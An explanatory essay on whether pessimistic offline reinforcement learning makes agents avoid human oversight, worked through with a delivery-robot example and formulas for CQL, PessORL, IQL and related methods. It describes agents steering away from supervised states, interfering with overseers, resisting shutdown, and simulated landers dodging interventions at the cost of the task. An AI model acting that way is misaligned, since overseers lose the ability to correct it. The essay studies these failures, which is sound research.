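# Does pessimistic value estimation lead AI agents to avoid human oversight?

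## What is the worry, and what are its parts?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns which actions bring it the most reward. The agent usually learns by trying actions out, but in offline reinforcement learning it learns only from a fixed log of past behaviour. No log covers everything, so many offline methods use pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of an option when there is little data about it. This is meant to make the agent cautious, because it might otherwise overestimate a poorly documented option and choose it.

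The worry is that this caution may also teach an agent to avoid human supervision, although nobody asked it to. People supervising machines tend to step in when something unusual happens, and unusual situations are often rare in a log. If pessimism lowers the estimated value of whatever is rare, it may also lower the estimated value of situations where people correct the agent.

### A robot at a junction

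Suppose a food delivery robot has to cross a busy junction to reach many of its customers, and a remote operator often takes over the driving there. *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Los Angeles and Chicago, where remote pilots take control at busy intersections. Suppose also that the log of our imagined robot holds thousands of trips along quiet streets and a few dozen across the junction.

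A state is the robot's situation at one moment, such as standing at the kerb with traffic coming. An action is what it does next. A reward is a number that the designers attach to each step, here 10 for a completed delivery and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the standard model, which Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, also use, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

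$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_t\Big],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Two functions keep track of what lies ahead. $V(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows its policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy after that. Many algorithms learn $Q$ by repeating the Bellman update, which rebuilds each estimate from the immediate reward and the estimates for the next state $s'$:

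$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

We can calculate the robot's best choice at the kerb using a discount factor of 0.9 and some made-up distances. From inside the junction, the robot makes the delivery on the second step, so the junction is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Crossing from the kerb is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A detour through quiet streets reaches the customer on the sixth step and is worth 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9, so the robot should cross. These values are the same whether the robot or the operator steers in the junction, because the reward counts only deliveries.

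### What a thin log does to the sum

In offline learning, the robot has to estimate these numbers from the log. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives healthcare and autonomous driving as typical uses of offline learning, since trying out an unqualified policy there is risky or expensive. The behaviour policy is the person or program that produced the logged actions. Coverage is how often a state or action appears in the log, and support is the set of states and actions that appear at all.

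Theorists measure coverage with a ratio. For each state-action pair, they divide its probability under a policy by its probability under the log's distribution, and then take the largest value. If the new policy would be crossing the junction at a given step with probability 0.2, and the log's probability for the same event is 0.002, the ratio is at least 100. A large ratio means that the learner needs more data. Steier (2025) explains in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that an infinite ratio rules out consistent improvement without further assumptions. An offline agent cannot collect the missing data itself, because the behaviour policy determines its coverage.

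A poor ratio is one symptom of distribution shift, a difference between the states and actions in the log and those the trained agent encounters. The Bellman update makes the problem worse because it takes the maximum over next actions. One accidental overestimate for a rarely logged action can become that maximum and spread backwards to every state that leads there.

Pessimism counters this by lowering the doubtful estimates. The algorithm in *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021), for instance, penalises high values at states that are absent from the training data, and is guaranteed to give them lower values than familiar states. Suppose such a method lowers the junction's value from 9 to 6 and leaves the values of the well-logged streets unchanged. Crossing is then worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, against 5.9 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour, even though no term in the calculation represents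 the operator. Any reduction above about 2.4 would change the choice in the same way.

(Some authors use "conservatism" for something else. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on work that penalises actions with large effects on what an agent could achieve later, which has nothing to do with how much data there is.)

### What counts as an intervention

An intervention is any act by which a person stops, blocks, replaces or takes over an agent's action. After an override, the action the agent chose (the intended action) differs from the action the machine carried out (the executed action). The different kinds of intervention leave quite different records in a log.

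In a takeover, a person temporarily does the agent's job. *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), an interview study with people who build and run delivery robots in five countries, found that the operator's involvement varies. Sometimes the robot halts and waits for a "go" command, sometimes the operator draws a path on a map, and if that fails, the operator drives. A takeover can produce a record of what to do in the difficult spot. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes how robot-learning systems use such records in different ways. HIL-SERL stores the human's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience, while RLIF treats the moment of takeover as a negative reward.

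Blocking an action is a smaller intervention. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human watched an agent play Atari games and checked each proposed action. When an action would have been catastrophic, the human replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent, and play continued.

An emergency stop ends the episode without showing what the agent should have done, so the log records what led to the problem but not how to recover from it. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, treat it as the simplest form of supervision to deploy, because it gives only one bit of information, stop or no stop.

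*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains why shutdown, which turns the agent off altogether, is a problem for an ordinary reward maximiser. If being off means a return of 0, the agent gains by preventing shutdown whenever it expects a positive return, and by seeking shutdown whenever it expects a negative one. The paper's goal is an agent that does neither. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows in a simple model that a robot can have a positive incentive to let a somewhat rational human switch it off if the robot is uncertain about what the human wants. Pessimism instead responds to uncertainty about what happens in situations with little logged data, so this result does not automatically apply to pessimistic agents.

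### Three ways for the count to fall

Suppose that in 100 deliveries the robot crosses the junction 40 times and the operator takes over in 20 of those crossings. After retraining, the operator takes over 5 times. The number of takeovers is the number of crossings multiplied by the share of crossings with a takeover, so the drop has at least three possible explanations.

One possibility is better behaviour, where the robot still crosses 40 times but needs help in only 5 because it does the task acceptably. Another is state avoidance, where the agent keeps away from states in which people intervene, even when the task requires entering them. The robot may cross only 10 times and need help in half of them, as before, while the other customers wait for the long detour or get no delivery. If a quiet street served those customers just as well, there would be little to object to. The third possibility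 is interference, where the agent disables, deceives or hides from the overseer. For example, the robot might cross 40 times and get into trouble in 20, but its video link is off in 15 of those and the operator never notices. Oversight avoidance includes state avoidance and interference, but not better behaviour.

Langlois and Everitt use a different category, the "adversarial state incentive", which is a preference for steering towards states where the overseer constrains the agent less. Their examples are hiding from oversight and disabling an off switch in advance, so the category includes both state avoidance and interference. The distinction between those two matters here because a pessimistic value estimate gives an agent an obvious reason to take a detour but no obvious reason to cut a video link.

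Companies present falling intervention counts as progress, and they may well be right. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that remote interventions per delivery by Baemin robots in Seoul fell to about one-eighth of the original figure over two years. Unless we also know how often the robots visited difficult places, this drop is consistent with all three explanations. The same article reports that a new model at the American company Serve Robotics cut interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than half in difficult, crowded environments. This result is more informative and suggests better behaviour, because the robots must still have been entering crowds.

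State avoidance occurs in laboratory experiments when designers reward agents for avoiding interventions. Pronovost and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander under an overseer that stopped it for descending too fast near the ground. An agent could avoid these stops by landing properly or by staying away from the ground, and the agent that learned from the intervention signal alone stayed away from the ground.

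### The hypothesis as a chain

The claim that pessimism leads to oversight avoidance needs four things to hold together:

1. The states where people intervene are thinly logged, or interventions cut the record short.
2. The learning method lowers the value of those states.
3. The agent can steer around them.
4. Steering around them reduces useful oversight.

Each part can fail on its own. Thin logging is the least certain part in the robot's case. Rojas notes that interventions cluster at crosswalks, construction zones and sudden obstacles, which make up a meaningful share of a typical walk. A robot that stops at every crosswalk to wait for a "go" command will produce a log full of crosswalks. If the company also keeps the operators' driving as demonstrations, the junction could be one of the better-covered places in the data. Emergency stops have the opposite effect, because the record ends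 just when it would become useful.

Pessimism's effect on the robot's choice depends on how much more it lowers the value of the junction than that of the detour. Subtracting the same amount from every route would not change the choice. The effect also depends on whether a method penalises unfamiliar states or only unfamiliar actions within familiar states.

The robot can steer around the junction only if another route exists and appears in the log. With no other route to the customer, it has to cross the junction or refuse the job. If nobody ever drove the detour, it would carry a larger penalty than the junction, so pessimism would send the robot towards the operator. *Dealing with the Unknown* describes its aim as leading the agent back to the area where it is familiar, and whether that area is free of supervisors depends on who collected the data and how.

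A detour can reduce useful oversight even if the robot is still monitored. *Navigating the Last Mile* reports that many companies passively monitor video and status data by default, and this would continue on the quiet streets. But people would no longer correct the robot at the junction or see evidence that it still cannot handle it. If the company retrains on the robot's own trips, the next log will contain even fewer crossings and the penalty may grow. This feedback loop is an inference from the definitions, and it would stop if someone deliberately sent robots across the junction to collect data.

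### "Systematically" and "unintended"

If the avoidance is systematic, and not just one robot's preference for a back street, it should recur across training runs and tasks, increase as the designers make the value estimates more pessimistic, and decrease when they add data about the avoided states.

In a stricter sense, Langlois and Everitt point out, a learning algorithm is avoidant only if the policy it produces depends on how the overseer modifies actions. The junction could have four versions, thinly or richly logged, each with or without an operator. Pessimism alone should, by definition, keep the robot away from both thinly logged versions, whether or not there is an operator. For the policy to depend on the overseer, the operator's presence must be part of why the logged data are thin, or at least reliably coincide with thin data. This dependence is weaker than an aversion to being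 corrected, but it would be enough for the worry.

"Unintended" excludes cases in which designers penalise interventions directly. Saunders and colleagues attach a penalty to every blocked action, and RLIF gives a negative reward when a takeover begins. An agent that learns to avoid interventions in these cases is doing what it was rewarded for, even if it does so in a way nobody wanted. The hypothesis concerns agents whose reward doesn't refer to people, such as the delivery robot.

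As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to test the whole chain. A proper test would train agents with more and less pessimism on a log that includes interventions, offer them a way around the overseer, and measure crossings and lost corrections separately from the total count. The lander experiments come closest. They show that an agent can find a way around its overseer and fail the task as a result, but the agents were learning to avoid interventions, the experiments didn't study pessimism, and the overseers were simulated. *Dealing with the Unknown* is relevant to how pessimism lowers value estimates and steers agents, but it has no overseer. *Q-OIL* (2026), among the newest work on learning from interventions, takes the opposite approach and uses people's corrections to guide where the agent explores.

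## How do pessimistic methods lower the value of rarely logged states?

Researchers have documented well one part of the hypothesis, that pessimistic methods lower the value of options the data covers poorly. Some methods penalise rare states, which leads the robot to stay away from the junction. Others penalise only rare actions, which leads it to behave conventionally once it is there.

### How missing actions become overvalued

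Ordinary Q-learning needs a value estimate for every action available in the next state, including actions that nobody took there. A neural network estimates these too, but no data constrain those estimates, so they may be far too high or too low.

Suppose four actions at the junction are missing from the log. Each is truly worth 5, and the network's error on each is +2 or −2 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the maximum of the four is 7 unless all four errors are negative, which has a probability of 1/16, so the maximum averages 6.75. The Bellman update then carries 0.9 of the 1.75 excess, or about 1.6, back to the kerb.

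*Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2022) points out that an agent that can act would choose the overvalued action, receive a disappointing return and correct its estimate. An offline agent never receives that return, so it can't correct its estimate this way.

Actions with only a few logged examples cause a similar problem. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, study this in a bandit, a one-state problem in which the agent picks among "arms" with random rewards. They prove that for any log size of 500 or more pulls, there is a two-armed bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 in which choosing the arm with the best logged average gives an expected reward almost 0.3 lower per pull than choosing the better arm. This can happen because an arm with few pulls may, by luck,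 have a higher logged average than the better arm.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this source of loss spurious correlation. They distinguish it from intrinsic uncertainty, which arises when the log doesn't cover the path of the best policy. Pessimism removes spurious correlation, but they prove that no method can eliminate intrinsic uncertainty. The robot faces intrinsic uncertainty if the best route runs through a thinly logged junction.

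### Deducting for small counts

The most direct remedy is to estimate values from the log and subtract an amount that shrinks as data accumulate. This is pessimistic value iteration. Rashidinejad and colleagues use the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat r(s,a) - b(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad b(s,a)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L}{\max(n(s,a),1)}}.$$

Here $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the average reward and the transition frequencies in the log, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair $(s,a)$ appears in the log, and $L$ grows with the confidence required. The result is a lower confidence bound, which the true value is very unlikely to fall below. Many online algorithms add a similar term as a bonus for exploring, and Jin and colleagues describe pessimism as the same term with its sign flipped. The approach is still standard; for example, *Statistical Foundations of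 Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) includes its bandit version in the chapter on offline learning.

The penalties add up along a route. Suppose the robot's penalty per step is 15/√n, where n is the number of times that step was logged, and the log contains 36 crossings and 10,000 passes along each quiet street. Each of the two junction steps then loses 2.5, and each quiet step loses 0.15. After discounting, the value of crossing falls from 8.1 to about 3.2, and the value of the detour falls from 5.9 to about 5.2. The log would have to contain 106 crossings, about three times as many, before the robot crossed again.

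The constants in the proofs produce much larger penalties. In the algorithm above, $L$ exceeds 2,000, so a state-action pair needs more than 2,000 samples before its penalty drops below the largest possible return. When the penalties leave no action with a positive estimate, the algorithm keeps its starting policy, which is the action most often logged in that state. At a rarely visited junction, it would therefore do what the logged drivers most often did there.

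Pessimistic methods come with a guarantee, and it is weakest at such a junction. *False Correlation Reduction* states the discounted version: *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) bounds the loss relative to the best policy $\pi^*$ by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 2\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $U$ limits the error of the estimated update for each pair. The sum covers only what the best policy visits, so gaps elsewhere in the log do no harm. But if the best policy crosses the junction, $U$ is large there, and an agent can take the detour at considerable cost without violating the guarantee.

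With neural networks, it also matters where the deduction is applied. Rezaeifar and colleagues explain that subtracting it from the reward achieves little, because training uses only logged state-action pairs, for which the deduction is close to zero. They subtract it instead from the estimated value of the next action, which may not be in the log. The two versions give the same policies when an algorithm computes everything exactly, but not when it learns from samples.

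### CQL penalises actions, not states

Counting breaks down when the states are camera images, because hardly any image occurs twice. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, needs no counts. It changes the loss that trains the value network:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal B}Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

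Here $\mathcal D$ is the log, $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $\hat{\mathcal B}Q$ is the usual Bellman target. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so that term pushes down the highest action-value estimates. The term after it pushes the estimates for logged actions back up. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the squared error as an anchor for logged actions, so the penalty falls mostly on unlogged ones. The penalty's strength is set by α.

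Every state in this loss comes from the log. Kumar and colleagues restrict the penalty in this way because training never asks for the value of an unlogged state, although they note that the finished policy may still wander into one. With exact tables and no sampling error, their analysis gives the estimated value of a policy π as

$$\hat V(s)=V(s)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\chi^2(s_t)\Big],\qquad \chi^2(s)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\beta(a\mid s))^2}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

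*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies χ² as the Pearson divergence between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. This divergence is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities, and its formula does not include the number of visits to the state.

In one example, the robot goes from the kerb to the junction to the customer's door. These states have true values of 8.1, 9 and 10, and α is 1.

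Suppose the log contains only a few visits to the junction, but the operator drove forward every time and the learned policy does the same. Then χ² is zero everywhere, and CQL doesn't change any of the three values, however rare the junction is.

Now suppose the operator drove forward on a quarter of the visits and waited on the rest, while the learned policy always drives forward. At the junction χ² is 1/0.25 − 1 = 3, so the estimate falls from 9 to 6. The kerb's estimate falls from 8.1 to 5.4, although the robot does nothing unusual at the kerb, because the Bellman update passes the lower value back. The well-logged detour is worth 5.9, so a policy of always taking it now looks better than one of always crossing. (If the log splits evenly between the two routes at the kerb, CQL deducts the same extra amount from both policies.)

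This derivation suggests that CQL can make the robot avoid a whole region, but only if the learned policy acts unusually inside the region and backed-up values carry the penalty to the place where the robot picks its route.

Sampling error grows as visits become fewer, and the guarantee that CQL underestimates value requires an α large enough to outweigh that error in every logged state. Because the same α applies to every state, one rarely logged state can require stronger penalties in all of them.

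Neural networks may also spread low values between states that look alike. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) write that CQL over-penalises some states, particularly those with few or no observations. Their evidence is a set of benchmark scores at different values of α, and these scores cannot separate the effect of rare states from that of unusual actions.

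There is clearer evidence that good actions lose value when they are rare. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that CQL's scores on two simulated locomotion tasks fell as more random behaviour was mixed into expert data. This may be because random behaviour shrinks the expert's share of the actions in each state, which increases the formula's penalty for choosing the expert's action. A few skilled corrections at the junction could lose value in the same way if most of the log there is clumsy driving.

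### Disagreement as a substitute for counts

Another way to avoid counting is to train several value networks on the same log from different random starting points. Where data are plentiful they should agree, and elsewhere they have less reason to. An ensemble penalty uses either the spread of their estimates or the lowest one:

$$Q_{\text{pess}}=\operatorname{mean}_i Q_i-\kappa\,\operatorname{std}_i Q_i\qquad\text{or}\qquad Q_{\text{pess}}=\min_i Q_i.$$

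Taking the minimum over more networks makes the agent more pessimistic. If the networks' estimates follow a bell curve, the minimum of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and the minimum of ten is about 1.5 below.

Some methods instead train a model of the environment to predict the next state, and use it to generate imagined experience. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two penalties based on such a model's uncertainty. MOPO's penalty is the variance of the predicted next state. MOBILE's penalty is the uncertainty in the Bellman target, which it estimates by sampling next states. If the robot can't predict which of two lanes it will end up in, MOPO lowers the value of crossing, but MOBILE should barely lower it when both lanes lead to the customer equally fast.

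For rare but valuable states, these penalties work like a penalty based on counts only if the models disagree more where the log has less data. They do in small problems. *Dealing with the Unknown* maps the disagreement between models across a simulated maze and finds it high where the log is sparse. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-armed bandit whose log contains only one arm, and reports about ten times as much disagreement on the missing arm as on the logged one.

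But networks of the same design, trained on the same log, can make the same mistake. If they all extrapolate from quiet streets and predict that the junction will be quiet too, their predictions will barely differ and the penalty will be close to zero. The penalty can also be large even at a thoroughly logged junction, because pedestrians are unpredictable. MOPO's variance includes this randomness, so more data won't remove the penalty.

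The proxy is less reliable in larger problems. *Dealing with the Unknown* says that its uncertainty estimates may be imprecise when states have many dimensions. Rezaeifar and colleagues tried a related novelty signal, a network's error in predicting the output of a fixed random network. In simulated robot tasks, this signal could not reliably distinguish logged state-action pairs from unlogged ones, so they switched to the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. An agent with a poor novelty signal avoids whatever the signal scores as novel, which may not be what is missing from the log.

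### PessORL penalises unfamiliar states directly

PessORL, the algorithm in *Dealing with the Unknown*, adds a third term to CQL's loss:

$$\varepsilon\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\phi,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\beta,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

The loss pushes values down under $d_\phi$, a distribution concentrated on unfamiliar states, and up under $d_\beta$, the distribution of logged states. In practice, PessORL makes $d_\phi(s)$ proportional to the disagreement among its environment models times $e^{V(s)}$, so the loss mainly lowers the values of states that look both unfamiliar and valuable. For example, a junction valued at 9 gets $e^3$, or about 20, times the weight of an equally unfamiliar junction valued at 6.

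In the version of the chain where the operator always drove forward, CQL deducted nothing. With exact tables, PessORL deducts $\varepsilon(d_\phi/d_\beta-1)$ from the junction's value. If the junction makes up 1% of logged states and 31% of $d_\phi$, and ε is 0.1, the deduction is 3. The junction's value falls to 6 because the state is rare, even though no action there is unusual. Of these methods, PessORL best matches the worry about state avoidance.

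PessORL often improves performance, too. *Dealing with the Unknown* compares it with CQL on 24 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark of simulated robots. PessORL has the higher average score on 22 of them, though often by less than the variation between runs. One of the clearest gains is for a hopping robot trained on mediocre data, where PessORL scored 76 points and CQL scored 63. On several expert datasets, both methods did worse than plain imitation, which the paper attributes to value estimates that are too low.

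PessORL's maze experiments used a log of about 1,000 expert trips from one starting point to one goal, and the tests began with the agent elsewhere in the maze. PessORL beat the other methods by steering the agent back to the area the log covered, as intended. In that maze, the logged area also led to the goal, so the experiments couldn't show what the agent would do when the task required leaving it.

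### IQL uses only logged actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the value of an unlogged action in the first place. It trains a separate state-value network by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[w\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],\qquad w=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a)>V(s),\\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and then uses $r+\gamma V(s')$ as the target for $Q$. With τ at 0.5, $V$ is the average over logged actions. As τ approaches 1, $V$ moves towards the best logged action, so IQL gets something close to a maximum without comparing guesses.

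This loss has no term that grows as the data become sparser. If the log contains a single crossing and it succeeded, exact tables would give the junction its full value of 9, even if the crossing succeeded by luck. IQL therefore protects against unlogged actions but not against small samples.

The method's caution comes mainly from how it builds the policy, which is by copying logged actions with weights of $e^{\eta(Q-V)}$. The earlier log has 36 crossings and 10,000 detours, and the estimated values at the kerb are 8.1 for crossing and 5.9 for detouring. With these numbers, the robot crosses about 3% of the time when η is 1 and about 72% when η is 3. It can therefore stay away from the junction even though its estimates favour crossing. A designer could make it cross more often by raising η, without collecting new data.

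### Trusting recorded outcomes for longer

Recent work tries to reduce the underestimation that pessimism causes. An ordinary Bellman update uses one step of recorded reward and estimates the rest. Kim and Oh introduced Conservative Peng's Q(λ) (CPQL), which keeps CQL's penalty but follows recorded trajectories for several steps (five in their experiments) and blends the recorded rewards into its estimates. The parameter λ, where 0 ≤ λ < 1, controls the blend. CPQL's estimates converge to the value of a mixture that follows the behaviour policy with weight λ and the learned policy with weight 1 − λ.

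The mixture departs less from the log, so the penalty in each state shrinks by the factor 1 − λ. In the chain with the hesitant operator, λ = 0.5 raises the junction's estimate only from 6 to about 6.2, because the mixture also copies some of the waiting and incurs the penalty again each time it waits. The kerb's estimate rises to 5.6, still below the detour's 5.9. Most of the increase in these estimates would have to come from a smaller α. Kim and Oh report that CPQL keeps its performance at small α on a simulated walking robot, whereas CQL's scores depend heavily on α.

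Across 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, normalised scores add up to 1,252 for CPQL, 1,033 for IQL and 1,010 for CQL. Across six maze datasets, the totals are 398 for CPQL, 378 for IQL and 304 for CQL. If α is large enough to cover sampling error, the mixture provably does at least as well as the behaviour policy. On low-quality data, though, following recorded behaviour for several steps can reduce performance.

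CPQL gives more weight to recorded outcomes when estimating the value of a rare but valuable state, so a few successful crossings can raise the junction's estimated value. An episode that ends in an emergency stop has no later rewards, so following it for longer doesn't show what a successful crossing would have earned.

### Planning for the worst model or the average one

Pessimism also has an interpretation as a robust decision problem, in which the agent prepares for the worst environment that the evidence allows. Ni and colleagues write $\mathfrak M_{\mathcal D}$ for the set of models consistent with the log and $J(\pi,m)$ for the expected return of policy π under model $m$. Conservative methods then seek

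$$\max_\pi\;\min_{m\in\mathfrak M_{\mathcal D}} J(\pi,m).$$

They differ in which models they admit and how strictly they apply the minimum. If nobody ever logged a crossing, the set may include a model in which the robot gets stuck in the junction forever, and a fully robust agent plans for that one. An uncertainty penalty is a softer version of the same idea. (The worst case here ranges over possible worlds, while a risk-sensitive objective such as CVaR can concentrate on bad luck within a single world.)

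The alternative to pessimism is to give each model a probability and maximise the average return, $\mathbb{E}_m[J(\pi,m)]$. The agent has a memory, so it can work out which model fits and adapt. In the bandit whose logged data covered only one arm, with an average reward of 0.5, a large enough penalty kept the pessimistic agent on that arm whatever the other arm's reward was. The averaging agent tried the unknown arm first and then chose between the two. It lost a little when the unknown arm was worse and gained clearly when it was better.

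NEUBAY, the full algorithm from Ni and colleagues, extends this to simulated robots, using 100 learned models. It picks one model for each imagined episode and continues the episode until the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the log, which often takes 64 to 512 steps. NEUBAY has no penalty, so it relies on these long episodes to control overestimation, because discounting shrinks the doubtful estimate at the end. With the delivery robot's discount factor, an estimate five steps ahead keeps 59% of its weight, and one 64 steps ahead keeps about 0.1%.

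Dropping the penalty did not make NEUBAY better overall. It averaged 80.1 points on the main D4RL locomotion benchmark, against 83.6 for the best conservative method, and 28.8 on D4RL's AntMaze tasks, against 64.9 for the best model-based competitor. It had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It ranked among the best methods on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. A log of mostly quiet streets with a few crossings may be closer to narrow coverage.

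The researchers also put penalties back into NEUBAY to isolate their effect. A mild penalty left the average score on the locomotion benchmark almost unchanged at 80.4, while the strongest cut it to 57.4. Heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets, but a penalty nearly doubled the score on one hopping-robot dataset, from 54 to 106. These scores measure how well an agent does its task, not how often it visits rarely logged states.

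If the delivery robot averaged over models, a promising junction would keep much of its value, and the robot might cross it to learn more. This approach is suitable only where trying things out after deployment is acceptable. For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues suggest reintroducing the penalties.

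## Are the states where humans intervene the ones that get penalised?

The hypothesis requires the log to have little data about the situations where people intervene. Interventions are rare in most logs of working robots and cars, but that may not be enough, because the situations could be very common even if people seldom intervene in them. Whether these situations are penalised also depends on what the log contains after a person steps in.

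### How often people intervene

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report disengagements. These happen when the safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or another concern, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. *New CA DMV Numbers*, a tabulation by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, gives an average of one disengagement every 19,234 miles for Waymo, 60,682 for Zoox and 646 for Nuro. The DMV didn't design the reports for comparing companies, and companies don't have to report disengagements for services run under a deployment permit.

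Robot operators step in more often, but still for a small part of the time. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) analysed four hour-long runs from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which teams of robots explore underground spaces. Operators drove the robots remotely for 8.65 minutes in total, or 3.6% of the time. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) also found that interventions make up a small share of the data from Sirius, a system in which a person watches a robot arm and takes over when it is about to fail. The share was about a fifth in the *Q-OIL* user study, where the robots were still learning.

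Humans usually intervene less as robots improve. *ARMADA* (2025), which describes a system for supervising several robots at once, reports that its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. The log may still contain as many difficult situations, because a robot also records the ones it handles alone.

### Rare interventions in common situations

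Suppose the delivery robot crosses a junction 10,000 times and the operator takes over on 20 of those crossings. The robot also enters a flooded alley 20 times, and the operator takes over every time. With a penalty of 15/√n per step, where n is the number of visits, the robot loses 0.15 at the junction and about 3.4 in the alley. Both places have 20 interventions, but only the alley has the large penalty that the hypothesis predicts.

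Many real interventions look more like the junction. Liu and colleagues observe that people intervene at critical points of a task. In one of the Sirius tasks, the robot has to fit a nut onto a column, so every successful run includes that step. Human drivers also take over for routine reasons, such as turns and red lights, which are common in any large driving log. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers from cars with driver assistance. Its main analysis uses 6,206 of them, leaving out unclear cases and takeovers that led into a turn, a lane change or a stop such as a red light.

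The underground robots are more like the alley example, because their operators intervened to send them into unexplored parts of the cave. But those interventions also added data about the new areas, which reduced the gap in the log.

The size of the penalty also depends on how finely a method distinguishes states. The training data may contain thousands of junctions but only one with a van parked across the kerb. A count-based method that treats them all as "junction" gives the blocked one the same small penalty as the rest, while a method that counts it separately gives it a large penalty. Neural networks have no fixed boundary between treating states as the same and treating them as different, so an intervention rate alone cannot show how large the penalty will be.

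### Training sets built around corrections

Engineers often collect or select data so that interventions become common. Each of Wang and Zhou's clips runs from 10 seconds before the assistance system disengages to 10 seconds after, so every clip contains a takeover. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, includes a comparison method that uses only the segments driven by a human as training targets. Sirius raises interventions to half of the training samples.

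Storage rules can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues limited the log to 500 runs, though one simulated task had produced more than 3,000, and compared five rules for deciding which runs to delete. Deleting the runs with the fewest interventions was the only rule that matched or beat keeping every run. Liu and colleagues suggest that runs with many interventions include a wider range of states. Deleting the runs with the most interventions would leave less data on the states where humans intervene, the states the hypothesis is about.

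These systems train robots mainly by imitation, not by pessimistic value estimation, so they show what logs can contain but not how a pessimistic agent would respond. Repeating samples also adds no new evidence, though it can shrink the penalty. If an engineer includes each of 25 trips 16 times, a simple count gives 400 trips and the penalty falls to a quarter of its original size.

### A supervised and an unsupervised route

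A small calculation shows how counts can decide whether an agent stays under supervision. Suppose a supervised route is truly worth 10 and has 25 logged trips, while an unsupervised route is worth 8 and has 400. Suppose also that the averages in the log are accurate, and that the method subtracts $b/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of trips and $b$ sets the strength of the pessimism. With $b=20$, the scores are

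$$10-\frac{20}{\sqrt{25}}=6\qquad\text{and}\qquad 8-\frac{20}{\sqrt{400}}=7.$$

The agent leaves the supervised route, although that route is better. The two routes score equally when $b(1/5-1/20)=2$, which gives a $b$ of about 13.3. Below that value, the agent stays on the supervised route.

More data can also change the choice. With $b$ still at 20, the agent returns to the supervised route once the log has 45 trips along it, still far fewer than 400. It also returns if both counts grow by a factor of more than 2.25, even with the ratio still at 1 to 16. The choice therefore depends on the absolute amount of data as well as the imbalance, and a large company's log might contain enough trips along both routes for the effect to disappear.

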